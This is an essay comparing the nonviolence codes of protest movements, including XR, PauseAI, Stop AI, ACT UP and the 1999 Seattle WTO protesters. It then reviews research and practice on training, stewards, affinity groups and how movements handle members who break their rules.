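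A movement that bans illegal activity doesn't have to define every offence itself. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, *You can't trust violence*, points out that it doesn't matter whether PauseAI treats property damage as violence, because it rejects illegal activity anyway. A newcomer who is unsure about a plan can ask a lawyer. However, PauseAI gives up all civil disobedience, and a government can narrow what its supporters may do by changing the law.

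Stop AI's founders wanted to break the law nonviolently, which PauseAI would not allow. The group has drawn on the work of Gene Sharp, an American political scientist whose 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* catalogues tactics including sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". In a September 2025 proposal, written shortly before a change of leadership, Stop AI endorsed roadblocks and barricades at the entrances of AI companies and data centres. It promised never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who did. The group remained committed to peaceful mass action after the change, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes a passage from its website on the success of nonviolent movements.

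The proposal does not define violence. This is a serious gap, because it also tells readers to do "everything possible, short of violence" if artificial general intelligence is only a year or two away. Someone who takes this literally needs to know exactly which acts count as violence.

According to *You can't trust violence*, Stop AI's definition of violence includes attacks on property. The essay supports this broad definition on the grounds that much of the public shares it and that attacks on property can escalate or injure people, especially when they involve fire. But it calls graffiti a grey area because most people would not consider it violent. Even a group with a broad definition therefore needs to give examples of what it counts as violence.

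Stop AI's proposal also has no rule about insults. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference and called a speaker a "fucking murderer", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. XR's and PauseAI's codes forbid such insults. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that by April 2026 Stop AI's new leaders had committed the group to nonviolence in its statements as well as its actions.

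Goldman also describes a rule on Stop AI's public forum that a stranger understood immediately, though it covered only what people wrote there. A newcomer asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The answer was a firm yes, and according to Stop AI, he stopped using the forum. Several months later, police arrested him over an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

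### Four test cases

The texts leave much open when applied to specific actions. The table gives the most natural reading of each group's rules and stated policy.

| Case | XR | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone cracks a window and waits for the police | Probably allowed if the damage is small | Forbidden | Forbidden if property damage counts as violence, which the proposal leaves open |
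| Protesters sit in front of an office door | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Someone goes on hunger strike outside an office | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed, with no written conditions |
| Protesters gather outside an executive's home | Probably forbidden | Unclear if the protest is lawful and quiet | Unclear |

The cracked window is closest to XR's own example. The planner's main difficulty there is guessing how much damage is too much, which PauseAI's supporters don't have to do.

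All three groups give a clear answer about the blocked door. When Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance for October 2024, one of its organizers stressed in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the protest would be peaceful and that the group refused to work with activists who had other plans. The rules are much less helpful once the sit-in begins, when an employee may try to climb over the protesters or someone inside may need an ambulance. Two more rules would cover most of these situations: keep emergency exits clear, and do not grab or push anyone who tries to get through.

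A hunger strike is harder to classify because it is usually lawful and the striker is the person most at risk. In September 2025, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter and two others went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. In December 2026, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, still saw a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

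None of the three groups' texts mentions hunger strikes. PauseAI asks protesters to create a hopeful atmosphere and avoid damaging the movement's reputation. A critic could cite those requests to object to a hunger strike, but a supporter could reply that the strike is peaceful and draws attention to the cause. Sharp's catalogue includes hunger strikes, so a Stop AI supporter has a better argument that they are acceptable. Because a hunger strike can kill the striker, the rules should do more than approve the tactic. They should at least require medical supervision and make clear whether the movement endorses the strike or the striker is acting alone.

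The most important gap is probably how the rules apply to a protest outside an executive's home. XR tells people in its principles to avoid blaming and shaming individuals, and explains in its nonviolence document that this keeps attention on the wider system and makes it easier for people in power to change sides. Protesting at one person's house is hard to reconcile with this principle, although the planners of a silent vigil could argue that theirs was respectful.

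PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which covers its events and online spaces, bans stalking, deliberate intimidation, and threatening people by sharing their private information. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The planners of a quiet protest on the public pavement outside a home will not think of it as intimidation, but the family inside may well, particularly after an attack like the one on Altman's home. Stop AI's proposal does not address the subject, and Sharp's catalogue even includes "haunting" officials, which means following them around as a reproach.

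A movement could settle the matter with one sentence: "Do not protest at anyone's home or share their home address." A stranger could apply this rule without judging how frightening they look. But no list of specific acts can cover everything, and some readers will treat whatever is missing as permitted. A sensible set of rules would start with a short list of firm prohibitions and use XR's perception test for anything else. In doubtful cases, planners could ask a named contact or act under a different name.

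### Seattle, 1999

The protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle show that problems can arise even when the rules are clear. The WTO, which oversees the rules of international trade, planned to open a major meeting there on 30 November 1999. That summer, activists from the west coast of North America formed the Direct Action Network to shut down the meeting by blocking the streets around the venue.

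The founding groups settled the date, the guidelines and the basic structure before they invited many others, so that newcomers would not have to negotiate everything again. Chris Dixon, a co-founder, lists the guidelines in Upping the Anti's *Remembering for the Future*: no violence, no weapons, no alcohol or illegal drugs, and no destruction of property. Even then, some organizers doubted whether they should or could ask people to follow them.

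The network made the guidelines easier to accept by limiting their scope. *How We Really Shut down the WTO* (Fifth Estate, 2000), a participant's account, says people agreed to them only for the action on 30 November, not as a philosophy of life. An activist who thought property damage was sometimes justified could still promise not to do any that day. Keeping the guidelines was the only mandatory agreement, and affinity groups decided almost everything else.

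Organizers divided the area around the convention centre into 13 sections, with perhaps 10 to 20 affinity groups working on each. Representatives from one section were worried about security, so they met separately in a nearby laundry. They began by accepting the four guidelines by consensus. The network also distributed more than 50,000 copies of a broadsheet about the WTO and the planned action, and trained thousands of people.

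On the morning of the protest, activists blocked every intersection around the venue. Some sat with linked arms, and others locked their arms together inside metal pipes. Delegates could not get in, and the morning session was cancelled. At about 10 a.m. the police began using tear gas and rubber bullets to clear a path. By late morning about 10,000 people surrounded the building, and a separate union march brought about 30,000 more into the city centre that afternoon.

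From mid-morning, a few hundred people in black clothes and masks broke windows at banks and chain stores. They formed a black bloc, in which people dress alike and stay close together so that the police cannot easily identify or seize anyone. Four days later, one group of participants, the ACME Collective, defended the attacks in its *N30 Black Bloc Communique* (1999), which described more than five hours of damage with sledgehammers, crowbars and slingshots. The targets included Nike, Gap, McDonald's and Bank of America, and people looted two of the shops.

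The collective argued that destroying property is not violent unless it takes lives or causes pain, and that corporate property does far more harm than a broken window. It defended masks because property damage of more than $250 could bring a felony charge in the United States. Its members said they had worked on the protests for months, so they probably understood the network's guidelines, but they had a different view of what was acceptable. Dixon recalls that some people in the streets had clearly never agreed to the guidelines.

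The guidelines also didn't cover what participants should do when someone else broke them. The collective accused self-described peacekeepers of at least six physical attacks on people who damaged property, including tackling and shoving them outside the Nike store. This is a partisan account, but if it is accurate, some people broke the rule against violence to enforce the rule against property damage. PauseAI's instruction to report breaches gives bystanders an alternative to using force, although reporting to an organizer would not have prevented much of the window-breaking in Seattle.

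The WTO talks collapsed on 3 December after delegates from more than 70 countries refused to accept the agenda. Some delegates later acknowledged that losing nearly two days to the protests had contributed to the collapse. But according to the *Fifth Estate* account, the press wrote endlessly about a few broken windows and mostly ignored the Direct Action Network. The black bloc had not used the network's name or accepted its rules, but it had acted in the same streets on the same day, and few television viewers would have been able to tell the two groups apart.

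Union leaders and other prominent organizers denounced the window-breaking. Other activists thought it minor compared with police violence, and some objected to it only as a poor tactic. The argument intensified at later summits, according to Upping the Anti.

### Diversity of tactics

Some organizers drew the opposite lesson from Seattle and stopped trying to get everyone to accept one code. They proposed a diversity of tactics, an agreement that groups may use different tactics, often with a promise not to denounce each other in public. Socialist Worker's *Diversity of tactics or unity in action?*, which criticizes the idea, describes it as an attempt to reconcile supporters of nonviolent blockades, supporters of peaceful marches and the black bloc. Each group would respect the others' tactics and keep its own actions separate.

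The idea was prominent at protests in Quebec City in April 2001, during a summit on a free trade area for the Americas. An existing coalition had planned to organize under strict principles of nonviolence. Then, according to SchNEWS, a British activist newsletter, both police and other activists turned on people taking confrontational action at a demonstration in Montreal, and mass arrests followed. Activists in Montreal and Quebec City responded by forming two groups, known by their French initials as CLAC and CASA. Kauffman writes in *Turning Point* that these groups pledged not to renounce "violence" or denounce any demonstrator's methods.

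The Quebec organizers planned separate zones based on how much risk people would accept: green for those who wanted to avoid arrest, yellow for nonviolent civil disobedience and red for more confrontational tactics. One participant, writing in Peace News' *Beyond violence and nonviolence*, had been uneasy about the concept but came away with a sense of "sweet unity on the street". Lisa Fithian, an American protest organizer, was more critical. In a 2001 interview with International Socialist Review, she cited Quebec as a case of people confusing strategies with tactics, because diversity of tactics had become a principle there.

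The dispute continued after the agreement. Common Dreams' *Globalization* (2002) reported that the movement's direct-action groups and unions had become increasingly divided over tactics since Quebec. The divisions deepened after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when moderate groups became less willing to accept even minor violence. Relations began to improve in June 2002, when the two sides protested against the same summit of world leaders from different Canadian cities, which separated them much more completely than coloured zones a few streets apart.

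The best-known version of the agreement is the St Paul Principles, which activists adopted before the 2008 Republican National Convention in St Paul, Minnesota. The groups agreed to:

1. respect a diversity of tactics and other groups' plans;
2. keep different tactics apart in time or space;
3. keep criticism inside the movement and avoid denouncing fellow activists in public or to the media;
4. oppose state repression of dissent, including surveillance and infiltration, and not help the police act against activists.

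The best case for the principles is that they work as a treaty between groups that recognize no common authority. Some protesters will not agree to a ban on property damage, as Seattle showed, but they may agree to stay away from a family march. Organizers can then tell participants roughly what risks to expect, which is especially important for anyone who could be deported after an arrest. In return, militants get a promise from their allies not to denounce them. The arrangement may also prevent fights between protesters and make it harder for the authorities to divide the movement by praising some groups and prosecuting others.

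The main objection is that the principles set no limit on tactics. Respect for a diversity of tactics could cover a sit-in, a smashed window or an assault on a guard, and the signatories haven't agreed on grounds for excluding any of them. The groups can ask someone to act elsewhere but not to stop. Even the separation depends on the most militant people keeping their promise, and if they break it, the police may use tear gas on everyone nearby.

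The ban on public criticism is particularly awkward for a movement whose name anyone can use, because a public statement may be its only possible response. The promise not to help the police raises a more serious problem. Transformer reported that in November 2025, when Stop AI feared that a senior member might attack OpenAI's staff, it warned the authorities and AI companies. Read strictly, the St Paul Principles would have forbidden the call to the police.

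A movement can adopt the useful parts of the agreement without accepting the rest. XR already comes close, since it forbids significant property damage under its own name but does not condemn other movements for it. XR could work with a more militant group on these terms if the two used different names and different streets. Any agreement between them should rule out violence against people and allow warnings to the police when someone is in danger. It should also let each group say publicly that an action was not its own, which is a narrower right than condemning the action.

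## Getting participants to keep the rules

People who know a movement's rules and agree with them may still break them when a police officer drags a friend along the road. In a movement whose name anyone can use, organizers often don't know who these people are and can do little to punish them afterwards. So organizers have to rely mostly on participants' commitment to the rules and on the influence of those standing nearby.

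### Why a protester stays nonviolent

Political scientist Jonathan Pinckney's *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements* (2016) offers a simple mathematical account of how participants decide whether to stay nonviolent. He defines a person's nonviolent discipline as refraining from physical violence, or threats of it, against people or property. A campaign's discipline falls as more participants turn to violence and as their acts become more frequent and more serious. Breaking a window is therefore a breach, but a much smaller one than a shooting.

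Pinckney pictures someone at an anti-government demonstration whose organizers have asked everyone to stay nonviolent. The person does so if

bₙᵥ − pₙᵥrₙᵥ + pₙᵥsₙᵥ > bᵥ − pᵥrᵥ + pᵥsᵥ

The left side is the value of nonviolent action (nv) to that person, and the right side is the value of violent action (v). On each side, *b* is the person's own preference for that kind of action, *r* is the severity of the repression they expect from the government, and *s* is the reward or punishment they expect from the campaign, with punishment as a negative number. The likelihood of a response is *p*.

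Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protester at a blockade would slightly rather throw a bottle (6) than sit still (5). She thinks there is a 50% chance of a response to either. The police would treat a bottle-thrower more harshly (4) than a sitter (2), and the campaign would mildly praise her for sitting (1) and mildly punish her for throwing (−1). The two sides are then:

- sitting still: 5 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5
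- throwing the bottle: 6 − 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5

She stays where she is. If the police become much rougher with people sitting peacefully, so that the 2 becomes a 5, the value of sitting falls to 3.0 and she throws the bottle. The campaign could prevent this by making its punishment three times as severe, which would lower the value of throwing to 2.5. It could also persuade her beforehand that nonviolence works. If her preference for sitting rose from 5 to 6, the value of sitting would be 4.0, which would also keep her in place.

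Pinckney uses the same probability, *p*, for the government's response and the campaign's, which doesn't suit a movement that anyone can join by name. The police may well catch the bottle-thrower, but the organizers may never learn who she is. If the chance of punishment by the movement is only 5%, a punishment of 3 lowers the value of throwing by just 0.15. The punishment would have to be 30 to have the same effect as before, and a movement that can do little more than remove someone from a chat group can't impose anything that severe. Her own preference for nonviolence affects her choice even if nobody identifies her.

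Pinckney also counts guilt as a punishment, such as the guilt of breaking a promise or letting down a respected leader, so punishment doesn't have to come from an organizer. A signed code of conduct may therefore influence a stranger who takes promises seriously.

### Repression, concessions and hierarchy

To test the theory, Pinckney started with nearly 18,000 actions by anti-government campaigns in 14 countries, including Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and Ukraine, between 1991 and 2012. For the main tests he excluded periods of democratic rule and campaigns that were mostly violent, which left just under 6,000 actions. He then estimated how various conditions changed an action's likelihood of staying nonviolent.

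| Condition | Change in the likelihood that an action stays nonviolent |
|---|---|
| Recent repression of nonviolent actions rises from none to total | Down 19% |
| Recent concessions rise from none to the highest level observed | Down almost 40% |
| The campaign seeks regime change or secession | Down 22% |
| The campaign has a hierarchical structure | Down 35% |
| Campaign leaders disagree visibly | Up 28% |

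The first figure is a difference in percentage points. The predicted chance of an action staying nonviolent was about 98% when the government had repressed none of the last 25 nonviolent actions in the country, and 79% when it had repressed all of them. The other figures are probably percentage points too.

Repression of the most recent action made no significant difference to whether protesters turned to violence. Protesters in these campaigns seem to have turned to violence more often after a long run of repression than in immediate anger. Pinckney takes some comfort from this, because organizers may have weeks or months to change their approach before discipline breaks down.

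The result for concessions surprised him because he had expected success to strengthen people's faith in nonviolence. He suggests that leaders may become overconfident and neglect training, or that moderates may go home satisfied while the militants stay. Both explanations are guesses, but organizers who have just won a concession would be sensible to prepare the next protest at least as carefully as the last.

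The results for hierarchy and disagreement also went against his expectations. He had thought a strong, united leadership would have more disciplined followers because it would be better at punishing violence. His preferred explanation for the opposite result is that participants who have a say in a campaign care more about its success and so gain more from staying nonviolent, which may outweigh a hierarchy's greater power to punish. People may also be less likely to take a disagreement into the street if they can argue about it in a meeting. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth suggested another possible explanation to him, that protest attracts rebellious people who dislike taking orders.

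This is encouraging for movements with an open name, but the evidence is indirect. Pinckney did not measure ownership, and he used hierarchy and unity as stand-ins for the ability to punish in his statistical tests, though a loose network of friends may punish people effectively by shunning them. The results on hierarchy and disagreement rest on only 965 actions in ten campaigns, nearly all of which had either no visible conflict or moderate disagreement. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if leaders tighten control because their followers are becoming violent.

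None of the results come from democracies, where protesters usually face less severe repression and can organize openly. The data include no campaigns like XR. A campaign without a hierarchy may also still know exactly who its members are.

### Three uprisings

Pinckney also compared three uprisings against post-communist governments, in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Georgia's was almost entirely nonviolent, Serbia's was mostly nonviolent, and Kyrgyzstan's was barely nonviolent. He wanted to know why they differed so much even though activists from the earlier uprisings had helped train those in the later ones.

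Leaders' commitment to nonviolence followed the same order. Mikheil Saakashvili, who led the Georgian opposition, repeatedly told supporters that even a small breach would give the government an excuse to attack them. Serbia's opposition parties mostly called for civil disobedience, but they also stockpiled weapons and had agreed to answer the police with equal force. In Kyrgyzstan, several leaders told their followers to stay peaceful unless the police or army cracked down. The Kyrgyz campaign had clear chains of command, but its discipline was the worst of the three because its leaders accepted some violence.

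The Serbian case is the most useful for a fast-growing movement. The student group Otpor ("Resistance") had kept almost perfect discipline for about two years, despite arrests and beatings. Nearly all the violence came on the last day, when hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade. Pinckney suggests that a small, selective group can stay disciplined under repression when a much larger crowd cannot, and that very rapid growth may make discipline even harder to keep. XR ran this risk when it grew quickly in late 2018.

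Punishment had some effect in these cases. Serbian leaders stopped and condemned protesters who went too far in attacking the police, while Kyrgyz leaders let violence go unpunished and encouraged some of it. This slightly weakens the case that ownership matters more than punishment. In a webinar, Pinckney (2017) said he was particularly convinced by patterns that appeared in both the statistics and the three cases. The link between repression and violence clearly appears in both. The result on hierarchy has less support from the cases, because all three campaigns had strong leaderships.

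### Pearlman's case for cohesion

Wendy Pearlman, a political scientist at Northwestern University, gives a different account of what keeps movements nonviolent. She wanted to explain why the Palestinian national movement used different methods at different times. *The Organizational Mediation Theory of Protest* (2011), the first chapter of her book on the movement, begins with the revolt of April 1936, which started with broad participation in unarmed protest. According to Northwestern University (2012), she found that Palestinian nonviolent protest peaked in the 1980s.

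Wendy Pearlman argues that nonviolent protest takes coordination and restraint, which only a cohesive movement can provide. In a fragmented movement, factions have new reasons to use violence as they compete with one another, and nobody has enough authority to stop them. She traces this pattern through a hundred years of Palestinian history and compares it with South Africa and Northern Ireland. In a 2012 article (summarized in civilresistance.info's *Wendy Pearlman*), she writes that cohesion "approximates a necessary condition for nonviolent protest" and judges it by the strength of a movement's leadership and organization and by its sense of collective purpose.

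Pearlman and Pinckney disagree less than they seem to. Pearlman is mainly concerned with factions that compete for followers and power, while Pinckney's data mostly compare campaigns that argue moderately with those that show no disagreement. A movement can argue loudly about its next action and still have a strong sense of purpose. Kyrgyzstan doesn't contradict Pearlman either, because cohesion can be necessary for nonviolence without being enough to ensure it. Badly fragmented movements that stayed nonviolent would refute her claim, but Pinckney's ten campaigns include hardly any serious fragmentation.

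Pearlman and Pinckney differ over leadership. Pearlman counts strong leadership and organization as part of cohesion, while Pinckney found less discipline in hierarchical campaigns. For a movement whose name anyone can use, the most practical way to reconcile these views is to build a shared purpose without a chain of command. The movement can also try to keep chapters from competing to be the most daring. Such competition is a danger according to Pearlman's theory, and a shared name makes it tempting.

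A later dataset provides evidence about the effects of discipline but little about its causes. In the thesis *Moving the masses*, Mitchell (2023) used daily news reports to measure discipline in 13 nonviolent campaigns in Africa between 1990 and 2006. Mitchell concludes that discipline makes success more likely and is associated with larger turnouts and greater resilience. Mitchell also studied two campaigns closely because they were exceptions. South Africa's had the lowest discipline of the 13 but succeeded with one of the largest mobilizations, while a more disciplined campaign in Egypt failed. The general pattern is suggestive at best because it rests on only 13 campaigns.

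### Teaching the principles on entry

Many activists already try to combine a shared purpose with local freedom. The best-known method comes from Momentum, an American training organization. Two of its trainers, Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra, presented what they call a hybrid model, which combines the planning of a structured organization such as a trade union with the speed of mass protest. According to The Ecologist's *Movement power*, XR adopted the model as its "bible".

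The founders exert most of their control before the movement grows, by agreeing on a strategy, a public story and a set of principles, which Engler and Saavedra call the movement's DNA. Local teams may then do anything within those limits. The trainers borrow Otpor's image of a sandbox with firm edges, inside which people can build whatever they like. They recommend keeping rules to a minimum and writing principles that address the problems a movement is most likely to have.

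After the launch, the founders are supposed to give up their power over others. If a local group drifts away from the principles, the founders talk to it and try to bring it back. The model has four defences against such drift:

1. a core leadership that maintains the principles, with monitors at large protests;
2. principles that newcomers accept when they join;
3. agreements that people accept before taking part in a particular action, along with active outreach;
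4. mass training.

Engler and Saavedra emphasize training most, because it "allows everyone to enforce those rules". Someone who has learned the principles can remind a neighbour of them without waiting for an organizer. This social pressure takes little effort and reaches people the leaders have never met.

The difficulty with training is the time it takes. Engler and Saavedra think the first training in a movement's DNA should take about five days, although they also describe putting new recruits straight into a two-day course. Few people with jobs or children can spare five days before their first march, so a movement that insisted on the full course would soon have to turn people away or break its own rule. When a movement suddenly attracts thousands of people, Engler and Saavedra advise scheduling sessions immediately, sending early trainees to teach in other regions, and accepting that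 some training is better than none.

ACT UP New York introduced newcomers to its principles through weekly meetings open to the public, which members called "the Floor". Newcomers could hear people argue about a proposed action before deciding whether to join it, and organizers could see how much support it had. The organization summed up its purpose in one sentence that ended with "end the AIDS crisis". A study guide to the documentary United in Anger compares this sentence to a credo.

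Openness took time, and ACT UP's members felt they had little. Jamie Bauer, one of its civil disobedience trainers, had come from the Women's Pentagon Action, a feminist anti-war group that discussed everything until everyone agreed. In ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Jamie Bauer* (2004), Bauer recalled that AIDS activists discarded much of this process because people were dying. Bauer thought the long discussions had at least taught people to respect one another. If Pinckney is right about ownership, participants may be less likely to keep the rules in a movement that drops such discussions altogether.

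### Rehearsal and role play

Agreeing to a rule in a meeting is easier than keeping it while a stranger shouts in your face, so trainers rehearse confrontations. Before the 1960 lunch counter sit-ins in Nashville, Tennessee, the minister James Lawson ran workshops in which Black students used role play to practise staying nonviolent. At the counters, white customers insulted them, pulled them off their chairs and put out cigarettes on their skin. The students stayed calm, and the city's lunch counters eventually desegregated.

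ACT UP's handbook *Civil Disobedience Training*, which borrows much of its material from the pacifist War Resisters League, describes the usual American format. Two trainers lead 10 to 25 people through a session of up to eight hours. Participants discuss the history of nonviolence and their fears, and learn what an arrest involves and what legal consequences may follow. They also act out confrontations, practise making decisions quickly, and learn how small protest groups work.

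The handbook advises anyone facing an attacker to keep eye contact, move slowly, say what they are about to do, and state something obvious, such as "You're hurting my arm." The reasoning is that attackers expect their victims to behave in a certain way, and an unexpected but unthreatening response may interrupt them. The handbook also puts listening ahead of winning the argument. Few people would think of all this during a scuffle, so it is worth practising beforehand.

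Many people will never attend an eight-hour session, so ACT UP also gave a much shorter one at a meeting before Target City Hall, a large protest in New York in 1989. According to fightback.nyc, a project that recreates an ACT UP meeting, people formed small groups, practised sitting down as if in the street, and let their bodies go limp as if the police were dragging them away. Trainers wanted to persuade participants to take the longer course, and to teach the basics to those who would not.

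Extinction Rebellion UK offers an introductory talk, a "Prepare for Action" course, sessions on legal rights and online courses that people can take alone. It describes the "Prepare for Action" course and the legal sessions as core training for protests. But under the group's Principle 10, nobody has to complete a course before acting in its name, so the people who most need the training can skip it.

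The number of trainers also limits how fast a movement can prepare people. XR gained 131 chapters in November 2018. Giving each one a single session in ACT UP's format, for up to 25 people, would have taken ten pairs of trainers about 13 weeks if each pair ran one session every weekend. Many more chapters would have formed by then. A movement that expects a surge should train its trainers before the protest likely to cause it.

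If there are too few trainers to reach everyone, they should start with the people who face the greatest risk of confrontation. Someone who plans to block a road needs rehearsal more than someone handing out leaflets. Organizers can also train one person from each small group to run a short practice with the others. This prepares people less well than a full session, but it reaches far more of them.

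### Affinity groups

ACT UP recommended that anyone considering civil disobedience join an affinity group. People often formed these groups during training sessions, and the handbook advised them to meet a few times before the action. Each group chose its own form of protest within the nonviolence guidelines.

The groups divided up several jobs. A spokesperson carried decisions to other groups, a facilitator ran discussions, and support people helped those who risked arrest. The handbook also lists "vibes-watchers", who presumably noticed when people were becoming tense or upset. A friend who sees you clenching your fists can suggest a walk round the block, while a steward who has never met you may not notice, and you may be less inclined to listen to a stranger.

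Pinckney suspects that participants strongly influence each other's behavior, although he did not include this in his model. Staying nonviolent is easier when everyone nearby is doing the same, and one person's violence can set off a chain reaction. If he is right, a few steady groups spread through a crowd may do more to keep it nonviolent than the same people standing together at the front.

ACT UP's handbook adds that groups whose members know each other are harder for a provocateur to infiltrate. It also warns participants to prepare to be separated from their group, since police lines and panicking crowds can scatter people within seconds. So everyone should know the rules and the plan, including those who usually rely on a more experienced friend.

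Trust within a group keeps it steady but can also make it unwilling to change its plans. XR's Tube group, for example, went ahead with its action despite strong objections from the rest of the movement. Friends who have prepared together for months may find it easier to disappoint thousands of strangers than one another. Regular contact between groups can help, especially if spokespeople report objections to their groups while plans are still easy to change.

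The handbook encourages each group to meet after an action to evaluate what happened. People can admit there that they lost their temper or nearly did, which they are unlikely to tell a large meeting. Trainers could use these accounts to improve the next role play.

### Stewards and de-escalators

Some people at a large protest will have no training and know nobody there. Trained volunteers called stewards, or marshals in ACT UP, can help with them. According to Rise and Resist, a New York protest group that offers marshal training, ACT UP planned its public demonstrations openly and expected the police to come. Its marshals gave people information, calmed difficult encounters and stood between the protesters and the police. This left everyone else free to concentrate on the protest.

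Extinction Rebellion (XR) UK sends trained de-escalators in white high-visibility vests to major actions and wherever it expects conflict, to keep tense situations from becoming violent. XR calls the approach "highly successful" but gives no figures to support this. Comparing the number of incidents at protests with and without de-escalators would help test the claim, but the comparison could be misleading because XR sends them to the protests where it expects the most trouble.

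Stewards need the crowd's consent. Engler and Saavedra compare them to white blood cells, which mark what doesn't belong in the body, and describe their work as "just reminding the crowd" of what it has already agreed to. This works only if most people know the rules. Otherwise, stewards will look like private police. Their training should therefore cover what they may not do, above all using force to protect property, as some peacekeepers allegedly did in Seattle.

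Good stewards cannot make up for leaders who tolerate violence. The Kyrgyz opposition had self-defence groups to keep order at its demonstrations, but the campaign still ended in battles with the police. XR's de-escalators cover only large or risky actions that they know about, so a small group that keeps its plans to itself will probably have none nearby.

### Agreeing how to end an action

Organizers usually plan the start of a protest in more detail than its end, although the last hour can be the most dangerous. People are tired by then, those who remain may be the most determined, and the police may have orders to clear the street. An ACT UP outline for planning a zap, the group's name for a quick and pointed protest, includes preparing a closing gesture or statement. It also includes deciding what to do if the crowd is larger or smaller than expected, the police interfere, or the target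 meets the demands before the protest begins.

The three uprisings Pinckney studied show why it matters how a protest ends. In Georgia, protesters began a long sit-in outside parliament. When a march towards the presidential palace threatened to turn into a confrontation, opposition leaders called off the sit-in and asked supporters to stop paying taxes instead. In Kyrgyzstan, protesters occupied regional government buildings and tried to hold them. The police removed them, people on both sides died, and the next day the opposition retook the buildings by force.

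Pinckney concludes that discipline tended to fail when campaigns depended on holding territory. His statistics do not clearly support this. He found little or no reliable difference between kinds of tactics, partly because many of the violent events in his data, such as shootings and riots, had no comparable nonviolent version. The lesson from the cases still seems sensible for a movement that blocks roads, because people who believe that losing the road means losing the whole protest will find it much harder to let the police take it.

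Without a leader who can call everyone off, participants need to agree beforehand on when the protest will end. This will not stop someone else from starting another protest, but everyone who wants to follow the agreement will know when to leave. In an action agreement, participants could commit to leaving together at 4 p.m., or earlier if anyone is seriously hurt or the stewards sound a horn. They should also agree on a meeting place away from the police, so that people who are angry or frightened do not have to go home alone.

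A clear ending also helps separate the movement from whatever happens next. If someone breaks a window at 6 p.m., organizers can show that their protest ended at 4. Some reporters will ignore the distinction, but a definite end time is much easier to defend than a claim that the protest gradually wound down.

### Evidence that training works

Activists and scholars widely believe in training, for some good historical reasons. USIP (2016), a report from the United States Institute of Peace, argues from past movements that education and training help movements plan, stay united and keep discipline. In her history of ACT UP New York, the writer and former ACT UP member Sarah Schulman (2022) writes that thousands of people went through civil disobedience training, that it did more than anything else to unite them around common values, and that the trainers became "a moral center". ACT UP may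 therefore have gained some of the cohesion that Pearlman considers essential, without having central control over its chapters.

Pinckney's comparison of three countries also suggests that training helps keep protesters nonviolent. Leaders in Serbia and Georgia received extensive training, while the Kyrgyz opposition's training was fairly limited. But the Kyrgyz leaders were also less committed to nonviolence, and the police fought their supporters much harder than in Georgia. Three cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from training, and Pinckney did not test training in his statistical analysis.

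Selection is another problem. The Nashville students and the early Otpor activists were brave, committed people who chose to prepare for beatings, so they might have been more disciplined than a random crowd even without workshops. Pinckney calls for direct studies of whether a short lecture can change how people behave, and whether it is better to teach leaders the theory or give ordinary participants practice.

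Such studies are scarce partly because they lack funding. *Investigating nonviolent action by experimental testing* contrasts nonviolence research, which has hardly any funds for laboratories or for paying participants, with military exercises that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The point about scale is fair, but a useful test of protest training would need far less than a military budget.

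The rarity of serious breaches makes it even harder to measure whether training works. Suppose that each of XR's 1,265 chapters in 2021 had a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the same invented rate as before, and that training halved it. If researchers trained half the chapters, they would expect about 0.3 breaches a year in the trained half and 0.6 in the other. They could wait decades without seeing a clear difference, even with training this effective.

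Researchers would do better to measure something more common, such as how often people shout back or push when an actor shoves them in a staged confrontation. Repeating the exercise a few months later would show how much of the training has lasted. When a course has more applicants than places, trainers could choose the first group by lottery and compare it with those still waiting. That would deal with the selection problem, because both groups would be equally keen to learn.

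## Dealing with members who break the rules or turn toward violence

Some members will break a movement's rules however well it trains them, and the others then have to decide what to do, often within hours. When anyone can use the movement's name, nobody can expel a person from the whole movement. But the people around a rule-breaker still control things that person may want, such as money, passwords, publicity and friendship.

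### From a private talk to a call to the police

The table lists the main responses, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Who can do it without a central authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private talk | Anyone the person trusts, usually a friend in the same affinity group | The friend may share the person's views |
| Mediation | A facilitator whom both sides accept | Either side can stall or ignore the result |
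| Loss of a role or account | Whoever gave the role or controls the account | It has no effect on someone who has neither |
| Disowning an action | Any group for itself, and the press team on the channels it runs | It may come too late, and the planners' friends may see it as a betrayal |
| Expulsion | Each group, but only from itself | The person can carry on elsewhere under the same name |
| Warning possible targets and the police | Anyone who knows of the danger | A mistaken warning can do an innocent person great harm |

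A group can start at any row of the table. Someone who swore at a security guard probably needs a talk with a friend. If someone has talked seriously about killing people, whoever heard it should go straight to the last row, without waiting for a vote or a meeting.

Disowning an action is milder than expelling someone, because it concerns a single act and lets the person stay. Disowning an action may also have legal effects, which is another reason to prepare the wording in advance.

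A group can take back an accused member's password at once and return it if the accusation turns out to be false. Expulsion is harder to undo, so the member should first hear the accusation and have a chance to answer it, ideally in front of people who aren't involved in the dispute. If someone may be in danger, the group can remove the member first and hold the hearing afterward.

### The communion wafer

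ACT UP's best-known disciplinary problem lasted only seconds. It occurred on 10 December 1989, when ACT UP and WHAM!, a women's health group, protested at St. Patrick's Cathedral in New York against Cardinal John O'Connor's opposition to abortion and to safe-sex teaching in public schools. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church* reports that more than 7,000 people gathered outside and that several hundred protesters entered the church peacefully.

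The people who interrupted the Mass acted as an affinity group "under their own volition", according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Some chained themselves to the pews and others lay down in the aisles. Gay in the 80s (2019), a history website, describes a plan for members to go up for communion and each make their own political statement.

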